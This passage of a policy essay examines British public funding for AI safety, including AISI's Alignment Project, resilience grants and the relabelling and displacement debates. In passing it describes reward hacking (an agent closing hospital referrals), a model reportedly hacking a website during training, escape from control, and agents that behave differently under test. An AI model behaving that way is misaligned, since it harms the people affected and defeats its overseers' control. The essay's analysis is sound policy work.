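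The drift claim is strongest if you count schemes rather than money or awards, because only one of the three schemes is wholly for alignment and control. This count gives a £4 million fund the same weight as a £27 million fund, but it may explain why people who follow the announcements think governments prefer to fund work on resilience and misuse.

### The search for an independent count

No known audit report or survey breaks down British public spending on AI safety by type of research. Journalists' figures are narrower. EconoTimes added up the security items in the October 2026 package, and Transformer estimated what one philanthropic funder had spent on alignment.

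The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), includes a summary of AISI's year by the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. He mentions tests on more than 30 models, access agreements with the main developers, and AISI's testing software, but none of the grant schemes.

The most promising source is the government's register of grants. The Cabinet Office's *Government grants statistics 2024 to 2025* comes with data on individual schemes and awards, which a researcher could use to check what a department paid and to whom. However, the register only covers grants funded up to the end of March 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Grants Statistics Bulletin 2024 to 2025* (March 2026). It would therefore include the start of the Systemic grants at most, and nothing from the Alignment Project.

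If the Cabinet Office keeps to the same timetable, data on the year to March 2026 will appear in spring 2027. Any Challenge Fund grant that began in April 2026 would not appear until spring 2028.

The later registers could help separate public from private money, because some of the Alignment Project's backers seem to pay through other organisations. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution. Canada pays through CIFAR. Neither sum should appear as a British government grant. If the other private backers also paid through other organisations, the project's awards in the register would add up to roughly what the department contributed. If they sent their money through the department, the register would overstate the public share, and only the department could correct it.

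## Whether broad definitions of safety help or weaken alignment research

Even full spending records would not settle whether it was wise to call so many kinds of research "safety". The argument that broad definitions weaken alignment research has three premises: researchers relabel their existing work to fit a funding call, money for research on resilience and misuse displaces money for alignment, and alignment is more neglected than either.

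Relabelling could waste an alignment fund even if no other scheme existed. Displacement does harm only if alignment needed the money more, so someone who thinks hospitals are badly unprepared could accept that displacement happened and welcome it.

### Relabelling

Suppose an economist who has studied auctions for 20 years applies to a new alignment fund, changes "bidders" to "AI agents" in her proposal, and wins a grant. If she then proves the theorem she would have proved anyway, the funder has paid for auction theory and recorded it as alignment research.

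Scientists have faced the same suspicion before. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a blogger recalled being at a seminar with social scientists at Lancaster University where someone asked whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if the label "nanotechnology" began to doom grant applications. The blogger first thought they would find another fashionable label and carry on as before, but on reflection the answer seemed less simple.

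Studies of targeted calls, in which the funder chooses the topic, give some evidence on how far researchers shift their work towards that topic. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, examined 21 calls that a Swedish foundation issued between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how closely each scientist's publications resembled the text of the call, then compared applicants with similar scientists who hadn't applied. The applicants' research moved further towards the call than the other scientists' did, but the study found no statistically detectable difference in how fast winning and losing applicants moved.

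Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal changes people's research by giving them new ideas and contacts. Scientists who were already moving towards a topic may also have been more likely to apply, which matching can only partly correct for. Either way, the money itself seems to have made little difference to what people studied. The measure could also mistake relabelling for a change in research, because a scientist who borrowed the call's vocabulary without changing her work could still score as more similar.

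Targeted grants had more effect in American medical research. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared scientists whose proposals to the National Institutes of Health were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years. A Research on Research Institute study of Swiss and Norwegian grants also found no lasting change in what scientists studied, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*.

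Changing research direction is also expensive. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding before agreeing to a 30% change in research, and he often saw changes of that size in the data. The average Alignment Project grant is worth about $600,000. The comparison is rough because a biologist may have to re-equip a laboratory, while a mathematician mostly needs time. Still, a grant of two years or less is unlikely to turn many economists into lifelong alignment researchers.

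The Alignment Project may not need researchers from other fields to change much. Bergemann and Morris, for example, can stay economists and still be useful, because AISI wants to know what mechanism design can contribute to alignment. The problem of how to question an AI agent that forgets each interview is new, even though the mathematics is familiar. Their work would dilute alignment research if they proved a result about ordinary employees and mentioned AI only in the introduction.

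A targeted call can also succeed by attracting better researchers. According to Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue the grants. This is close to Irving's bet that alignment had never had the best researchers from other fields. A single good theorem from someone who never works on alignment again could justify that bet, but building a field takes longer. If the effect fades as it did in American medicine, 2030 or 2031 would be a good time to check whether the first grantees still publish on alignment.

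The Swedish result also suggests looking at the Alignment Project's more than 700 rejected applicants. If writing a proposal changes what people study, some of them may have moved towards alignment as much as the winners did. Counts of awards or money would not show this growth.

Narrow calls give researchers more reason than broad ones to relabel their work to fit. A researcher who wanted to study hospital contingency plans could say so in an application for a Systemic grant. To win money from the Alignment Project, she would have had to present the plans as a defence against misaligned AI. Relabelled projects also distort the record more under a narrow call, because readers assume that everything an alignment fund supports is alignment research. However, assessors can hardly reject a proposal as off-topic when a call is so vague that it welcomes any innovative work on safe AI.

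### Displacement

Displacement is easiest to see in a fixed budget. The Challenge Fund had £5 million for four priorities, so a £200,000 grant to help a power company recover from attacks would leave £200,000 less for control research. Canada's larger research programme has a similar problem, because alignment teams and teams working on forged evidence draw on the same C$27 million.

The argument is weaker if a broader definition makes the budget grow. Ministers can defend resilience both to the Treasury and to voters who have never heard of alignment but who understand why a hospital should stay open. When the AI Security Institute opened the Systemic grants, it said that tackling the risks would "boost public confidence" in AI and lead to long-term growth. Without a case like this, there might have been no grants.

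Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that recognising a wider range of risks would bring more people into the discussion, which could increase funding for AI safety research as a whole. This is plausible, but they reviewed scientific papers rather than budgets, and they give no example of a government that spent more on alignment because it had first agreed to fund other work.

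Ministers may be able to make the case for alignment research without appealing to resilience. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the British government said that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", according to Transformer. If the Treasury accepts that, alignment researchers can themselves argue that their work supports economic growth.

It is also unclear whether resilience can easily compete with alignment research for money. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who favour resilience, complain that governments have neglected it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government does badly. Ordering a few AI companies to act is much simpler,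 and it puts the burden on the firms that create the risk.

Britain's October 2026 package is a counterexample, because the Treasury allocated £295 million to biosecurity and cyber-defence in one announcement. That still doesn't prove that security spending displaced alignment funding. Without the package, the money might have gone to ordinary disease research, the armed forces or something unconnected with AI. Proof would require a budget document showing that officials considered more money for alignment and chose resilience instead, and no such document is public. The lack of a second Alignment Project round looks suspicious beside the new security spending, but AISI has given no reason for it.

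At least one piece of evidence counts against displacement in the early period. In 2024, AISI opened its first resilience grants, with £4 million available. Transformer dates the announcement of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to the same year, so another British public body was backing technical safety with nearly 15 times as much.

A broad definition can also hurt alignment research even if it diverts no money from it. A minister asked in Parliament about uncontrolled AI can answer that the government is spending £415 million on AI security. The answer would be true, but most listeners wouldn't know how much of the money is for tracking diseases. If the spending were reported under narrower headings, the minister would have to give a smaller number and might face pressure to increase it.

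Losing public money also matters less when private funders would have paid for the research anyway. A company has some reason to fund research on how to stop its agents from deceiving customers, because the results would improve its product. It has less reason to fund the conceptual work that OpenAI wanted outsiders to do. Government funding therefore adds the most to alignment when it pays for theory that no company needs for its next model.

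Resolution's private grant weakens even that case for public funding, because it pays for theoretical alignment research on a larger scale than the Alignment Project did. A pound of public money for alignment theory therefore probably adds less than it did in July 2025. Some of the case remains, because a field with one large donor and one large employer could easily miss a good idea that neither likes.

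Public money may add more when it funds resilience than when it funds alignment. Banks and technology companies can afford to defend themselves, but Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that lack good defences. It calls existing industry schemes important but insufficient. Few philanthropists are likely to pay for a small council's backup systems. Someone who considers alignment the more important problem could therefore still reasonably want the next pound of public money spent on resilience, if private donors would fund the alignment work anyway.

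### Which need is greater

Supporters of resilience first argue that making models safer has limits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which AISI cited when it opened the Systemic grants, points out that powerful models become cheaper to train over time. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can train such models, some will leave out the safeguards and others will remove them. A government that relied only on changing models would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, perhaps eventually individual citizens.

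Restricting models also has a price. A model that knows no virology can't help a terrorist, but it can't help a medical student either.

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to reduce harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who has them. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping someone will reveal a password. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can also train staff to recognise such emails and restrict who sees sensitive files (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents among the real ones can make the stolen files less useful to a foreign government (remedy). None of these measures requires the company to know which model the criminal used.

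They compare this with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also adapt to climate change, for example by building flood defences. The OECD estimated that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. A field can therefore fund both, but the right share for AI can't be inferred from this figure.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to work on models, and they apply it to loss of control as well as misuse. One danger they describe is that institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until nobody can oversee them. Their suggested defences include human approval for high-stakes decisions, which AISI would call control. They also suggest investing heavily in making AI systems do what people want, even where people can't supervise them effectively. This is alignment research, so a minister who followed their advice would have no reason to cut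 it.

Adaptation works less well when there is no time to learn. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that some AI risks could cause irreversible damage even if left unchecked only briefly. Hospitals have backup generators for blackouts, but nobody has a comparable plan for recovering if an AI system permanently escapes human control.

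Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. For example, a phishing email is usually an ordinary email that asks somebody to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The useful defences are therefore those that act where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

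This is a good reason to spend misuse money outside the model, but it is a weaker argument against alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is primarily about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An example is the hospital agent that closes referrals to shorten the waiting list, even though no one is hiding a criminal purpose from it. The hospital can still protect patients by taking away the agent's power to close referrals, but it will have the same problem with the next task unless someone improves the training.

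*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects a blanket rule. It recommends deciding case by case whether to intervene in the model, the surrounding system or the place of use. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children.

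The larger disagreement is about systems much more capable than today's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their assumptions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough to limit the risk.

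Alignment is one useful kind of research among several if people can reliably contain a system that has the wrong goals. Otherwise, resilience work can give alignment researchers more time but can't replace their research. AISI is closer to the AI Futures Project here, because it expects control methods to become unreliable as systems grow more capable. Both sides can cite an incident reported in October 2026, in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website during training. There was apparently no malicious user, so stopping misuse would not have prevented it, but better website security might have.

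People who put alignment first also argue that time is short. Irving said at the launch of the Alignment Project that progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development" (Transformer). He warned that very capable misaligned systems could act beyond human control, with global consequences. Bengio wrote for the UK AISI project page that preventing harmful behaviour by AI was crucial to "securing our collective future". Both men had a stake in the fund, Irving as AISI's chief scientist and Bengio as an adviser to the project.

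Another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, wants provable guarantees because a solution has to survive "optimization pressure". A capable system searches through many ways of reaching a goal and may find one that gets around a safeguard. An informal check that stops a careless employee might fail against such a system. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, added that technical research could clarify how severe the risks are. That should appeal even to people who doubt the danger is large, since the results might prove them right.

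These statements support a protected budget for alignment, but none is an argument for a narrow definition of safety or less money for resilience. A government can provide a protected budget under almost any definition. The Alignment Project had one, while alignment researchers who applied to the Challenge Fund had to compete with applicants working to protect power stations.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to defining AI safety by any single danger. They fear that treating safety as mainly about human extinction excludes researchers with other concerns, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt such predictions against safety measures in general. To show that the field is already broader, they reviewed 383 papers and found eight kinds of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a slightly corrupted image that causes a classifier to fail.

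This breadth comes partly from their search method. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness. They also searched mainly peer-reviewed papers, up to 1 November 2023, and acknowledge that they left out most preprints and the online forums where much of alignment is discussed.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings could support the case for funding alignment research, since a funder looking for neglected subjects might start with their smallest group of papers. That group was on "undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. But the paper put some research on misaligned goals in another group, so the count doesn't measure how neglected alignment is.

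### The complaint that "security" was too narrow

Many critics of AISI's new name in February 2025 thought its definition of safety had become too narrow. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that a "more pared back approach" could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also objected to the neglect of inequality and jobs.

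UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected to the move away from bias and transparency. Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, worried about who would decide what data companies use to train their models. He told The Independent that if the government ignored the question, it would leave the decision to the largest internet platforms.

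These critics could point to Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. Kyle replied in his written statement to UK Parliament that AISI's work had never centred on deciding what counts as bias, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through a Fairness Innovation Challenge. This partly answers Birtwistle, who had said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan. But a separate competition can't do everything he wanted from AISI, which has access to unreleased models and could test them for bias before release.

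Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different complaint. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the risks of military AI, but feared that systems would be declared ready after a superficial check when attackers could still break into them or extract sensitive training data. In the institute's statement, she asked for safety evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry and didn't mention bias or jobs.

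In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers have to show that a system meets a threshold for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West want the same for AI models in defence, and consider arguments about existential risk speculative. In their view, people who use "safety" to mean preventing a future AI system from escaping control are the ones who changed its meaning.

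Alignment researchers could reply that the older methods don't yet cover their problem. Engineers can set a limit on how often a brake may fail and then test thousands of brakes. Nobody knows how to set and verify a similar limit for an AI agent that may behave differently when it recognises a test. That is a reason to develop better methods and, as Khlaaf and West could fairly say, not to use the agent in a weapon.

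Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation thought AISI had been too concerned with risk from the start. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti regretted that the government was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks when it could have created an institute to spread good practice in using AI.

The critics disagree partly because they compare AISI with different things.

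| Critics | Compared with | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who believe in the drift | AISI's early work on models | Too much resilience and misuse |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Sunak's promise to cover every risk | Too little on bias, inequality and jobs |
| AI Now Institute | Established safety engineering | Too little independent scrutiny of military AI |
| Center for Data Innovation | An institute that promotes good uses of AI | Too much attention to risk |

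The first two complaints could both be true, although they sound contradictory. A government could narrow its definition of safety by no longer studying biased hiring software and broaden it by counting disease surveillance as AI security. Alignment might gain nothing from either change. The critics would also disagree about Queen Mary's project on safety skills in the workplace. Those who want AISI to work on models would see it as a diversion, while those who remember Sunak's promise could see it as one of the few grants to fulfil that promise.
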